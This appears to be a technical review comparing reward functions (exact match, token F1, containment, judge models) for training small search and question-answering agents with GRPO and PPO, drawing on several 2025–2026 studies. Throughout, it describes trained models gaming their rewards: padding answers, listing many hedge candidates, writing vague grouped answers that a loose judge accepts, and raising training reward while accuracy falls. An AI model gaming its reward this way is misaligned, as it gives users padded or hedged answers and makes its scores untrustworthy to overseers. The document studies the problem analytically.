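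Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) made the most careful of the three comparisons in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*. They trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, only on MuSiQue questions, using GRPO with five rollouts per question, and tested it on the same seven benchmarks as Xu and colleagues. They compared exact match, plain token F1, and F1 with a *format floor*, which is Chen and colleagues' rule that a well-formed answer sharing no word with the reference still earns 0.1.

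They ran each reward with three random seeds, which set the question order and rollout sampling. Because of the budget, the runs ended at different steps, so the main comparison uses each run's best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) up to step 180, which every run reached. The last column covers a longer period of training for seed 44. Before training, the model scored 9.2%.

| Reward in training | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean | Seed 44, best up to step 312 |
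|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 31.8% |
| Token F1 | 31.3% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 30.5% | 35.2% |
| F1 with format floor | 32.2% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.7% | 30.9% |

When the runs were compared at the same point, 180 training steps, the exact-match reward gave the lowest score with every seed. It also gave the lowest average score when Jayadas and colleagues graded the same checkpoints by token F1 or containment. The results don't show which of the two F1 rewards is better, because the floor helped with two seeds and hurt with the third.

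If the reward made no difference, exact match would come last all three times with probability (1/3)³, or 1/27 (about 3.7%). That figure applies only if the researchers had predicted that exact match would lose. Jayadas and colleagues had singled out exact match as the reward to test but had not registered that prediction, so they also give 2/27 (7.4%) for a two-sided test and 3/27 (11.1%) for the chance that any one of the rewards comes last every time.

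Jayadas and colleagues also picked each run's best checkpoint using the same test questions they report. Choosing the best of 18 or more noisy scores inflates every run's reported score, perhaps unevenly. Exact match trailed plain F1 by 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points, and they consider only the 6.9-point gap clearly larger than this selection effect. With further training that gap fell to 3.4 points, and the exact-match agent overtook the one with the format floor. They can't rule out that the exact-match agent just learns more slowly.

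These rankings all use test scores because the rewards logged during training are on different scales. In the first ten steps of Jayadas and colleagues' runs, the agents gave exactly correct answers at nearly the same rate, 4.5% to 4.8%, but their mean rewards were 0.045 with exact match, 0.072 with F1 and 0.113 with the floor. Later in the seed-44 runs, the agent with the floor reached the highest reward of the three, 0.358, but its peak exact-match rate in training was the lowest, 20.5%. The exact-match agent's reward peaked at 0.216 and its exact-match rate at 21.6%. Reward can also mislead within a single run. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

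### When a whole group scores zero

The main argument for partial credit is that it can help the agent learn from questions it always gets wrong. With GRPO and exact match, the agent learns nothing from such a question, because all its rollouts earn the same zero. *TeaRAG* (2025), another system for training search agents, cites the sparseness of exact-match rewards as its reason for using F1.

The size of the problem depends on how often the agent succeeds. If each rollout earns some reward with probability *p*, independently of the others, a group of *n* rollouts earns nothing at all with probability

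$$P(\text{all zero}) = (1-p)^n$$

Jayadas and colleagues' agents began with an exact-match rate of about 4.6%. If all questions were equally hard, about 79% of groups of five rollouts would have no correct answer at that rate, falling to 31% once the rate reaches 21%. The true shares are higher because real questions differ in difficulty and failures cluster on the hard ones.

Token F1 reduces the number of all-zero groups, which provide no training signal, but perhaps by less than expected. In the first ten steps, the mean F1 reward exceeded the exact-match rate by only about 0.026. If a partly matching answer typically earns 0.4, about 6.5% of rollouts had a partial match. Adding these to the exact matches would cut the share of all-zero groups from 79% to roughly 56%, which would about double the number of questions that provide a training signal.

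The format floor has more effect at this stage. At the start of training, more than 70% of rollouts ended without a usable answer. With the floor, a finished wrong answer earns 0.1 and an unfinished rollout earns 0, so any group that contains both provides a training signal. Roughly four in five groups would contain both. However, this signal mostly teaches the agent to finish rather than to find the right answer.

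Jayadas and colleagues hypothesize that exact match did worse because of the all-zero groups. They couldn't test this directly because they didn't record how much the rewards varied within each group. The exact-match runs had the smallest gradients with every seed, which is consistent with the hypothesis. None of the runs diverged, which suggests that the training signal was weak rather than unstable.

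Other parts of their results fit this explanation less well. All-zero groups are most common early in training, when the agent rarely succeeds, so exact match should have started slowly. Jayadas and colleagues report that its reward instead rose fastest at first and then levelled off. Agents trained with each of the three rewards also peaked at about the same exact-match rate on the training questions, between 20% and 22%, and differed only on the test benchmarks.

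Trainers can also reduce empty groups without partial credit, by taking more rollouts per question or choosing questions of suitable difficulty. At a success rate of 4.6%, a group of 16 has no correct answer 47% of the time, compared with 79% for a group of five, and Jayadas and colleagues acknowledge that a larger group might be the real remedy. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* selected questions by making 256 attempts at each candidate. It kept harder questions that the model got right 2.5% to 10% of the time and easier ones it got right up to 50% of the time. Together with removing faulty questions, this left far fewer groups with identical rewards and improved the agent's test scores.

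### When one shared word counts as much as a correct answer

Partial credit has a drawback under GRPO because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the reference is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and the four rollouts answer "Stanford", "Caltech", "Harvard" and "University of California at Los Angeles". All four are wrong, but the last shares the word "of" with the reference, so its token F1 is 2/(6 + 4), or 0.2.

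The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.2, and after the division the last answer gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a correct answer would get in its place. The agent therefore learns as much from an accidental match on "of" as from finding the correct university.

With all-or-nothing rewards, the division does little harm. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training models to recommend products, proves that with eight rollouts per group and rewards of 0 or 1, the scaling stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant. Fractional rewards have no such limit. If the smallest possible difference in reward is 1/*n*, the division can magnify it *n* times, though the paper treats this as a worst case. One of its runs with averaged rewards diverged after about 850 steps, but another trained normally once the researchers controlled output length.

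The usual objection to dividing is that it magnifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of how agents fail under reinforcement learning, shows that the noise in a question's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards, so questions whose rollouts score almost the same produce the least reliable updates. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved results when the rewards came from a learned model of human preferences, which gives every answer a slightly different and somewhat unreliable score. It made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. Token F1 probably falls between these two cases, because many of its scores are zero but a low positive score may reflect either a near miss or a shared preposition.

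*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares variants of GRPO by how they treat the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the university example, the match on "of" would then get an advantage of 0.15, while a fully correct answer in its place would get 0.75. DAPO keeps the division but discards groups whose rollouts all score the same. This saves computing time but doesn't address accidental matches. Division has its most extreme effect in a group of two, where it leaves only the sign of the difference, so 0.2 against 0 has the same effect as 1 against 0 (*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, 2026).

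Another fix is to change the reward. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts any token F1 below 0.3 as zero. This removes the credit for matching "of" but not for answering "Michelle Obama", which still scores 0.5 when the reference is "Barack Obama".

It is unclear how much this matters for search agents. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO and found no clear gain from dropping the division. But that test appears to have used a judge that marks answers right or wrong, the case where the division is least harmful. Jayadas and colleagues kept the division throughout, and their F1 agents still did better than their exact-match ones. Accidental matches didn't ruin training in that setting, although the agents might have done better without them.

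### Why did the F1 agents stop answering?

Xu and colleagues traced the failure of their F1 runs to *answer avoidance*, in which agents often stopped giving a final answer. At both model sizes, the overall score dropped sharply at certain points in training, and the share of rollouts with a final answer dropped at the same time. Accuracy among the remaining answers was fairly steady.

Their explanation is that a missing answer and a wrong one both earn zero. With nothing to lose by staying silent, the agent takes the easier path and avoids the effort of reasoning. They therefore added two penalties to the reward:

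$$R_{F1+} = F_1 - 0.1 \cdot [\text{no search}] - 0.1 \cdot [\text{no answer}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. With this reward, called F1+, the avoidance disappeared and the agents overtook those trained on exact match.

The tie at zero can't be the whole explanation, because exact match has the same tie and gives zero to more answers. If the reference is "Barack Obama", the answer "Obama" gets zero under exact match but 0.67 under F1. Every answer scores at least as high under F1 as under exact match, so F1 gives the agent at least as much reason to answer. Test scores for Xu and colleagues' 7B exact-match agent indicate roughly how large this incentive is. Its answers averaged about 0.50 under F1 and 0.42 under exact match, compared with zero for not answering. Neither reward penalizes reasoning, so the agent also gains nothing by reasoning less.

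Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, report an experiment that bears on this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with the Search-R1 recipe and an exact-match reward, then tested it on questions whose supporting passages they had removed from the search index. The prompt allowed the agent to abstain. Abstaining and answering wrongly both earned zero in training, just as in Xu and colleagues' account. But over three seeds the rate of abstention fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps. Here the tie went with more answering, as one would expect when a guess costs nothing and might be right. (Writing that one abstains is a deliberate act, and may not respond to training in the same way as failing to finish.)

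Xu and colleagues' own paper also has a case of answer avoidance without F1. In an earlier experiment they trained with exact match and a prompt that required written reasoning. That run collapsed too. The agent piled up reasoning tags, and in the end it often failed to search properly or to answer. In one example, asked when the first Curious George book came out, the agent finds a passage giving 1941. It then repeats "1941" over and over inside its reasoning tags and never submits it. (The dataset's reference answer is 1939, so the submission would have earned nothing anyway.)

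This suggests that answer avoidance is a training failure that can occur with either reward. Adding penalties that encourage answering prevents it, but that doesn't establish that the tie at zero caused it. Xu and colleagues don't report a run of exact match with the same penalties, so the advantage of F1+ over exact match could come from F1, the penalties or both. At 7B, that advantage is only 0.7 points when scored by exact match, and F1+ is behind on two of the seven benchmarks.

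In Jayadas and colleagues' experiment, the exact-match agents failed to answer more often than the F1 agents. On the four multi-step benchmarks, 22.8% of their rollouts ended without a usable answer, compared with 12.7% for plain F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the format floor. Every agent did best with two searches. Among finished rollouts with that many, accuracy was 38.6% for exact match, 37.8% for plain F1 and 34.1% for F1 with the floor. These figures suggest that exact match's lower overall score came mainly from unfinished rollouts. They don't show that exact match made the model better at answering, because the agents finished different sets of questions.

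These agents mostly failed by running out of tokens. In training, the rollouts without a usable answer were almost exactly those that reached the 8,192-token limit. The F1 agents learned to stay within it. By the end of training, only about 1% of their rollouts reached the limit, compared with 10% to 36% for the exact-match agents, depending on the seed. In the longest run, plain F1 cut the number of searches per question from 6.6 to 3.4, while exact match barely changed it. Jayadas and colleagues suggest that under exact match, finishing with a wrong answer earns no more than running out of tokens, so most attempts give the agent no reason to be brief. The tie at zero does seem relevant here, but it hurts exact match rather than F1.

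The format floor breaks that tie, and GRPO's division makes even a small difference powerful. Yang and colleagues prove this for the opposite case, a penalty *λ* for wrong answers. In a group of *G* rollouts with *k* abstentions and no correct answers, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{abstain}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

The penalty *λ* cancels out, so penalties of 0.01 and 1 push the agent equally hard towards abstaining. When Yang and colleagues tried a penalty of 0.1 with standard GRPO, the agents abstained on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. With that penalty, an agent maximizing expected reward should abstain only if its chance of being right is below 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

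The same arithmetic applies to a reward for finishing. If four of five rollouts finish with wrong answers that share no words with the reference and the fifth doesn't finish, a floor of any size gives the fifth an advantage of −2. That fits the low abort rate of the agents trained with the floor. However, with seed 42, the floor raised the share of valid answers by 8.9 points but exact match by only 0.9, so about one additional answer in ten was correct. With seed 44, it lowered exact match. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* likewise found that a small reward for finishing with a wrong answer made almost no difference to performance.

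### What could reconcile the results?

The training algorithm may explain the difference in results. GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all score zero, but Xu and colleagues' main comparison used PPO, which has no groups. PPO can still learn from a rollout that earns nothing if the critic predicted a reward of, say, 0.4. F1 therefore lacked its main advantage in the one comparison it lost. Song and colleagues used Reinforce++, which in its standard form compares rewards across a whole batch of questions, so a question that the agent always gets wrong still affects training.

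However, Xu and colleagues also compared algorithms under the exact-match reward, and GRPO had no obvious disadvantage. It averaged 43.3% at 7B, compared with 42.2% for PPO, and 31.5% at 3B, compared with 29.7%. GRPO collapsed more often, and it used five rollouts per question while PPO used one. Still, if all-zero groups were severely hampering exact-match training at these sizes, GRPO should have done worse. No one has yet tried both rewards with both algorithms in the same setup.

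Model size and dataset difficulty may explain more. Jayadas and colleagues trained a very small model on the hardest of these datasets, and at first it almost never gave an exact match. A 7B model training on Natural Questions and HotpotQA succeeds far more often. If every question were equally hard, a model with a 40% success rate would fail all five rollouts on a question only about 8% of the time. Partial credit should matter most when correct answers are rare, and that is also where the evidence for it is best. But Song and colleagues' result at 7B doesn't fit this explanation unless their exact-match run failed for some other reason. Its odd scores on 2WikiMultiHopQA suggest it might have.

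The prompt also affects the scores. With exact match as the reward, Xu and colleagues raised the 7B model's average from 40.3% to 42.2% just by no longer asking for written reasoning. The 3B model's average rose from 28.9% to 29.7%, a gain about as large as the difference between exact match and F1 at that size. They compared the rewards only with the prompt that didn't ask for written reasoning, while the other two studies let the model reason first.

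Exact match's 3.1-point lead in Xu and colleagues' 7B runs could also be due to chance. They report no repeat runs, and in Jayadas and colleagues' experiment, runs with the same reward but different seeds differed by 3.0 to 5.2 points at step 180. Chance is a less likely explanation for the answer avoidance, since it appeared at both model sizes.

The choice of checkpoint can hide or expose such a collapse. In Jayadas and colleagues' run with seed 43, the plain F1 agent's test score fell steeply between steps 130 and 190 and then recovered. Their table doesn't show the drop because it reports each run's best checkpoint. Researchers who scored the same run at a fixed step could have concluded that F1 training fails.

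Jayadas and colleagues conclude that F1 does better than exact match unless the agent starts avoiding answers, and that the cause of this avoidance is still unknown. Their plain F1 runs, like the ones that failed for Xu and colleagues, had no format floor and no penalty for not answering, but theirs did not collapse into answer avoidance.

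## Do trained agents add extra words and extra entities to be safe?

Trained agents add extra words and entities to be safe when the reward gives credit for including the reference answer and deducts little or nothing for other content. Researchers have reported both, and some reduced the problem by changing only the reward. However, some models write very long answers without such training, so length alone is poor evidence of hedging.

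### Extra words

Sun and colleagues chose token F1 for ZeroSearch after a reward they call exact match led to very long answers, which they saw as attempts to include the right one.

That reward was probably a containment check, because models trained with strict exact match in other experiments have tended to produce short outputs. Song and colleagues' exact-match run produced shorter responses during training than their F1 run, and Xu and colleagues saw a similar difference in answer length. Song and colleagues' containment run, by contrast, produced padded answers.

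The answers could also have grown longer through drift. Early in training, when almost no answer earns a reward, exact match doesn't push answers to be longer or shorter. The explanation that the agent added words to include the right answer could be a guess, and Sun and colleagues report no answer lengths or scores that would settle the matter. Either way, the episode is weak evidence on whether F1 is better than exact match, because if containment caused the padding, strict exact match would have removed it too.

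Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MaskSearch*, describe the same problem in more detail. They trained search agents with half of the reward for correct formatting and half for the answer. Using a 7-billion-parameter model, they compared three ways of scoring the answer. The first was token recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the agent's answer. The agent trained on it added a lot of irrelevant information, and its responses became much longer. Its recall was high, but a judge model rated its answers worse than those of the other two agents.

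The second reward subtracted a penalty for length. If |*a*| is the length of the answer and |*g*| the length of the reference, the score was

$$\text{recall} - 0.2\cdot\min\left(\max\left(\log_2\frac{|a|}{8|g|},\,0\right),\,4\right)$$

This made the answers much shorter, but Wu and colleagues observed that the agent now listed candidates within the allowed length. The penalty is zero until the answer is eight times as long as the reference, so an agent can list eight names of similar length without a penalty. Doubling the list to sixteen names adds a penalty of 0.2, but still raises the expected reward if the eight new names have more than a 20% chance of including the right one. The penalty also stops growing at 0.8, when the answer is 128 times as long as the reference, so a complete match always scores at least 0.2.

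The third reward came from a judge, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which marked each answer right or wrong. The agent trained this way scored 34.7 points higher than the one trained on recall and 19.5 points higher than the one with the length penalty. These margins probably flatter the judge reward, since a Qwen model of the same size also marked the answers in the comparison. (Wu and colleagues' main results, oddly, use token recall as the test metric, and under that metric a longer answer can never score lower.)

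### Length limits

A simpler remedy is a strict limit on answer length. In *R1-Searcher++* (2025), a successor to their first system, Song and colleagues again rewarded containment match and found that the model could easily exploit it with longer answers. They therefore counted any answer of more than ten words as wrong, which they say reduces the problem.

A ten-word limit rules out paragraphs but leaves room for five two-word names. An agent unsure which of three such names is correct can list them all in six words and get the full reward if any of them is correct. The limit also makes the reward impossible to earn when the reference answer is longer than ten words, as a long book title might be.

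How trainers enforce a limit also matters. *CoRe* (2026) describes a case outside question answering, in which a model rewrites queries for a video search engine. Its reward depended on how much better the rewritten query matched videos that users had clicked than videos they had ignored. In a pilot run, the model learned to add clauses naming several things the user might have meant. These clauses raised the score because the program that scored relevance slightly favoured word overlap and the clicked videos covered a wider range of topics than the ignored ones.

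The pilot also had a length limit, but the scoring program enforced it by cutting off the end of the query. Text beyond the limit therefore didn't lower the reward, and the reward didn't distinguish a model that increasingly exceeded the limit from one that stayed within it. Song and colleagues' rule gives an overlong answer zero, so it at least discourages the model from exceeding the limit.

### A containment reward that worked well

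A containment reward does not always lead to padding. *LoongRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions about roughly 16,000 tokens of documents in the prompt, without searching. Its reward is even more lenient than ordinary containment, because an answer earns 1 if it contains the reference or the reference contains it, and 0 otherwise. The paper compared this two-way check with three other rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the table, NarrativeQA questions are about long stories and QASPER questions are about research papers.

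| Test benchmark | Token F1 reward | Judge reward | Exact-match reward | Two-way containment reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 79.5 | 80.0 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 86.4 | 87.6 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| MuSiQue | 58.0 | 60.0 | 66.3 | 65.6 |
| NarrativeQA | 46.6 | 52.3 | 51.0 | 58.4 |
| QASPER | 55.0 | 54.5 | 54.9 | 63.6 |
| Average | 65.1 | 65.2 | 69.2 | 72.4 |

The two-way check had no real advantage over exact match on the first three benchmarks, which are also the sources of the training questions. Its lead comes from NarrativeQA and QASPER, where answers are often phrases that can be worded in many ways. One would expect leniency to help there, but padded answers would also gain the most there if the test was as lenient as the training reward. Exact match beat token F1 by about four points here, which is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding, although this comparison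 involves no searching.

Wang and colleagues present their reward as a way to limit reward hacking, but in principle it has a larger loophole than the ones above, because an answer earns full marks if the reference contains it. "New" is therefore enough when the reference is "New York City", and if the program compares raw characters, the single letter "e" matches most English names. Checking whether the answer contains the reference can also produce false matches. For example, when the reference to a yes-or-no question is "no", the answer "unknown" contains it.

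The good results suggest that the model didn't exploit these loopholes much. One reason may be that it rarely produced such answers, so training had little to strengthen. Another may be that it was often fairly sure of its answer and so had little to gain from naming other candidates. The documents were in the prompt, and Wang and colleagues had removed questions that a larger model failed on all eight attempts.

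### Extra entities in A²Search

An extra word is usually padding, but an extra entity may be correct. Most datasets list one reference answer per question, so an agent that gives two valid answers looks as if it is hedging. *A²Search* tries to remove this confusion by finding the missing answers before training. For example, one MuSiQue question asks who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love?". The performer, Rodney Crowell, released music on more than one label, so the dataset's answer, Warner Music Group, and the alternative, Sony Music Entertainment, are both defensible.

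The researchers took 49,938 questions from MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Natural Questions and had five existing search agents attempt each one 16 times. They removed every attempt whose answer meant the same as the reference answer. If an agent never found the reference answer to a question, they removed all its attempts at that question, assuming it was too hard for that agent. After they also removed duplicates, 208,829 attempts remained.

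Four commercial language models then read each attempt and judged whether the search results supported its answer. The researchers kept an attempt if at least three of the four accepted its answer, which left 19,529. Two of the paper's authors checked a sample of 100 and agreed with 96% of them. When a single vote was enough, they agreed with only 64%. Finally, one of the four models merged answers that differed only in wording, such as "five" and "5". The process gave 19% of the questions at least one additional reference answer. The share was 7% for 2WikiMultiHopQA, 19% for Natural Questions and 28% for MuSiQue.

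The agents then trained with GRPO on the softened answer-set F1 described earlier. A list with at least one match earns 1 − *α*(1 − F1), where *α* is the size of the penalty, and a well-formed list with no match earns 0.1.

The program counts distinct references, so if an agent gives two synonyms for the same reference, only one counts as a match. The agent therefore can't raise its score by rephrasing an answer. The constant *α* determines how much its score drops when it lists wrong answers alongside a right one.

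Suppose the question has one reference answer and the agent lists ten guesses, one of which is right. Its answer-set F1 is 2/11, or 0.18, and its reward is 0.84 if *α* is 0.2, 0.67 if *α* is 0.4 and 0.35 if *α* is 0.8. If the agent instead gives one answer with probability *p* of being right, it earns *p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) on average. At *α* = 0.2, this is more than the reward for ten guesses only if *p* is above 0.82.

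This comparison assumes that the ten guesses are certain to include the answer. More generally, if *k* guesses have a total probability *S* of including it, the expected reward is

$$E[R] = 0.1 + S\left(0.9-\alpha\,\frac{k-1}{k+1}\right)$$

The formula also gives how probable another candidate must be to be worth adding. The table shows this threshold as a share of the combined probability of the candidates already on the list. The last column shows the results of training the 7-billion-parameter model with each value of *α*.

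| *α* | Reward for ten guesses, one right | How sure the agent must be to name only one | Share needed by a second candidate | Share needed by a tenth candidate | Answers per question in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 82% | 8% | 0.5% | Rose rapidly |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 64% | 17% | 1.3% | Settled at a moderate number |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 27% | 42% | 5.9% | Stayed close to one |

With *α* at 0.2, the model quickly learned to list many answers so that at least one would match, and its recall rose. The researchers chose 0.4 as a compromise between precision and recall. The comparison is some of the most direct evidence that the penalty for extra answers determines how many an agent gives, because the same model trained on the same kind of data and only *α* changed.

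It also suggests that the additional answers at *α* = 0.2 were mostly hedges. Suppose the agent is certain that A is correct and thinks B is also on the reference list with probability *q*. Adding B raises the reward by *α*/3 if B is on the list and lowers it by *α*/3 if it isn't. The agent should therefore add B when *q* is above one half, whatever *α* is. Lowering *α* gives the agent no new reason to report a second valid answer and only reduces the reward it loses by guarding against having no valid answer at all.

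The same reasoning may explain why the agent gave only one answer at *α* = 0.8. Only 19% of the training questions had more than one reference, so an agent that couldn't tell which questions were ambiguous should have left the second answer out.

### Is the final A²Search agent hedging?

The researchers argue that the agent they kept, with *α* at 0.4, adapts to how ambiguous a question is. They ran the 7-billion-parameter version on eight benchmarks and counted its answers. For seven of the benchmarks, they also estimated how many questions have more than one valid answer, using the same screening procedure as for the training data.

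| Benchmark | Average answers given | Questions where the agent gave more than one | Questions found to have more than one valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 2.26 | 47.1% | 19.7% |
| HotpotQA | 1.53 | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Natural Questions | 1.50 | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| PopQA | 1.42 | 25.0% | 14.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 1.33 | 21.2% | 8.6% |
| TriviaQA | 1.31 | 15.4% | 7.0% |
| Bamboogle | 1.31 | 13.6% | 8.0% |

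The last two columns rise and fall roughly together, which supports the researchers' interpretation. But the agent gave several answers about twice as often as the screening found several valid ones. The screening certainly misses some cases, since it requires three votes out of four and can only find an alternative that one of the five earlier agents gave. It is hard to say whether these missed cases explain the whole difference.

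The eighth benchmark, AmbigQA, is harder to reconcile with the claim. It consists of questions from Natural Questions for which human annotators wrote down the alternative answers, 2.1 per question on average. The agent gave 1.45 answers per question there, and only one answer 77% of the time. It gave far more on MuSiQue, where it is also much less accurate, with an answer-set F1 of 30% compared with 48% on AmbigQA. The number of answers therefore seems to follow the agent's uncertainty at least as closely as the ambiguity of the question. (The agent may also have learned that questions in the style of MuSiQue tend to have several answers, because they did in its training data.)

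The averages also include a few very long lists. On MuSiQue, the agent gave more than three answers to 6.9% of the questions, and those lists must have had about eleven entries each for the overall average to be 2.26. Few MuSiQue questions can have eleven valid answers. But with *α* at 0.4, an agent with no good candidate has an incentive to write such a list, because a tenth entry raises the expected reward if it has more than 1.3% of the probability of the first nine. The 3-billion-parameter agent almost never gave more than three answers and averaged 1.23.

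Giving several answers did improve the scores. On the four multi-step benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter agent trained with additional reference answers got an answer-set F1 of 48.4%, compared with 44.4% for a version trained on the same questions with only the original references. But answer-set F1 rewards moderate hedging, so the gain could come from recognising ambiguous questions, hedging on difficult ones, or both.

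### Ranked lists in medicine

A doctor may well want a list of candidate answers. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce such lists, with the most likely answer first. They turned multiple-choice medical questions into open-ended ones, each with a single reference answer, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three different rewards.

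The first reward gave full credit if any item on the list contained the reference. The second divided that credit by the position of the first matching item, so a correct answer in third place earned one third. The third also divided by position, but a judge model decided whether an item meant the same as the reference. The accuracy in the table is the share of questions for which a judge found the right answer anywhere on the list. The rank score is the average of one divided by that answer's position.

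| Reward in training | Average items per list | Accuracy | Rank score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.4 | 40.0% | 33.1% |
| Any item contains the reference | 5.9 | 56.6% | 40.3% |
| The same, divided by position | 17.0 | 61.6% | 44.9% |
| Judge model, divided by position | 4.5 | 60.9% | 48.7% |

None of these rewards penalizes length. Dividing by position reduces only the credit for the correct item, so guesses added after it change nothing. If no correct item has appeared yet, another guess can only help. The agent therefore does best under all three rewards by guessing until it runs out of candidates.

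The lists grew under all three rewards, but by very different amounts. The second reward produced the longest lists, even though it gives less for a late match than the first does. The last two rows may differ because of wording. A program that compares text may reject "heart attack" and accept "myocardial infarction", so it makes sense to list both under the second reward, while a judge model accepts either one. The judge reward produced lists about a quarter as long with nearly the same accuracy, so most of the extra items in the longer lists were of little use.

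Taveekitworachai and colleagues also trained a model to give a single short answer, rewarding it when the answer contained the reference. The model often put several answers inside the box meant for one. This raised its reward in training, but the judge at test time was instructed to penalize such answers. Judged accuracy was 25.2%, compared with 43.2% before training. On the list task, this model also often put several answers into a single item.

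A judge model with loose instructions does not prevent this. In a smaller experiment, Taveekitworachai and colleagues simplified the prompt for the judge that provided the training reward. The trained model began to write vague answers and to group several answers together, which the judge accepted. Its training reward was higher, but its rank score on the test questions fell from 48.7% to 26.2%.

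The longest lists came from other starting models. Two smaller Qwen models and two models already trained in reasoning averaged more than 700 items per list after training with the first or second reward, too many for a doctor to use. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest that these models repeated themselves towards the end and had become less likely to write the token that ends an answer. Most of the extra length may therefore not be hedging, since repeating a diagnosis does not raise the chance of a match.

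Some models wrote very long lists without this training. MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, averaged 95 items when asked only for a list, and 483 when the prompt also asked it to reason step by step. The same change of prompt took the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 2 items to 186. A model trained only to imitate written solutions to multiple-choice questions averaged 142. All of these lists were repetitive. The 17-item lists in the table were long but varied, so they are better evidence of hedging than the 700-item lists.

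Rewards without a length penalty may still contribute to the repetition, because they do nothing to discourage it once it starts. A fifth starting model, already trained with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, did not develop the repetition under the same rewards.

Some of the extra diagnoses were also right. For one test set, medical experts had separately recorded all the answers they considered valid. Taveekitworachai and colleagues compared 1,149 lists from the judge-trained model with these annotations and found 43 that had counted as wrong but included a valid answer.

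Models might also list extra entities in their reasoning before the answer. When *LongTraceRL* (2026), which trains models to reason over long documents, gave partial credit even to rollouts with a wrong final answer, the average test score was 57.1, compared with 59.0 when only correct rollouts received that credit. The paper says that the change biases the model towards listing entities that look like the expected ones, but the evidence for this is indirect. The model earned less of the partial credit than the one trained under the stricter rule, which would be surprising if it had learned to collect entities efficiently.

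### Extra answers from finished research agents

Published training experiments mostly use small open models, but *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar behaviour in commercial systems. Its benchmark has 900 research tasks, many of which require a complete list. One task is to list every country with between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%.

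A judge model compares the agent's answers with the reference set and sorts each response into one of four categories. A response is *fully correct* if the two sets are the same and *fully incorrect* if they have nothing in common. It is *partially correct* if it includes some but not all of the references, whether or not it also includes wrong answers. It is *correct with extraneous answers* if it includes every reference and at least one wrong answer, which Gupta and colleagues call the hedging failure mode. One of their examples is an agent that answers "Brazil and Italy" when asked who won the 1994 World Cup.

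The table gives results for ten agents and models from 2025. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how often an agent that had found every reference also added something wrong.

| Agent or model | Fully correct | Correct with extraneous answers | Share of complete lists with extraneous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 10.3% | 13% |
| GPT-5 Pro, high reasoning | 65.2% | 8.1% | 11% |
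| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.4% | 6.6% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6% | 9.9% | 15% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 11.7% | 21% |
| o4 Mini Deep Research | 40.4% | 7.8% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.9% | 5.9% | 19% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 24.0% | 4.2% | 15% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 2.9% | 15% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12.8% | 1.9% | 13% |

An agent can count towards the middle column only if it finds every reference answer, which the weakest models seldom do, so their low figures there don't show that they hedge less. Among complete lists, between 10% and 21% include extraneous answers, and this share has no obvious relation to ability. Most differences between neighbouring rows are also within the margin of error, which is about two percentage points for the stronger agents in the middle column.

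The category measures hedging imperfectly. It leaves out a response that lists fifteen guesses but misses one of the references, because that response counts as partially correct. It also includes mistakes that aren't hedges. An agent that misreads a column of immunisation rates may add a country with complete confidence. In another of Gupta and colleagues' examples, a list of the planets includes Pluto, which might come from hedging or an outdated source. An agent may also list the same entity twice under different names. The reference set itself may lack a valid answer, as *A²Search* found for about a fifth of its training questions.

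Gupta and colleagues rank agents by answer-set F1, which they describe as a strict penalty for guessing, but the penalty is mild for long lists. With eight reference answers, an agent scores 0.94 if it gives all eight plus a wrong one, and 0.93 if it gives only seven of the eight. An agent aiming for a high F1 should therefore include a doubtful ninth item if it is about as likely to be right as wrong. Under the fully correct measure, an answer with either mistake scores zero.

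We can't tell from the counts whether a training reward caused the extra answers. The ten systems differ in size, search tools and training, and the benchmark includes no information about the rewards used to train them. It also has no version of any of these agents trained on a different reward. The instructions may matter just as much, since asking for a complete list encourages an agent to include borderline cases. Gupta and colleagues also score only the final answer, which they acknowledge makes it hard to tell sound reasoning from a lucky guess. Separating hedges from mistakes would require knowing how likely the agent thought each item was to be correct when it added it.

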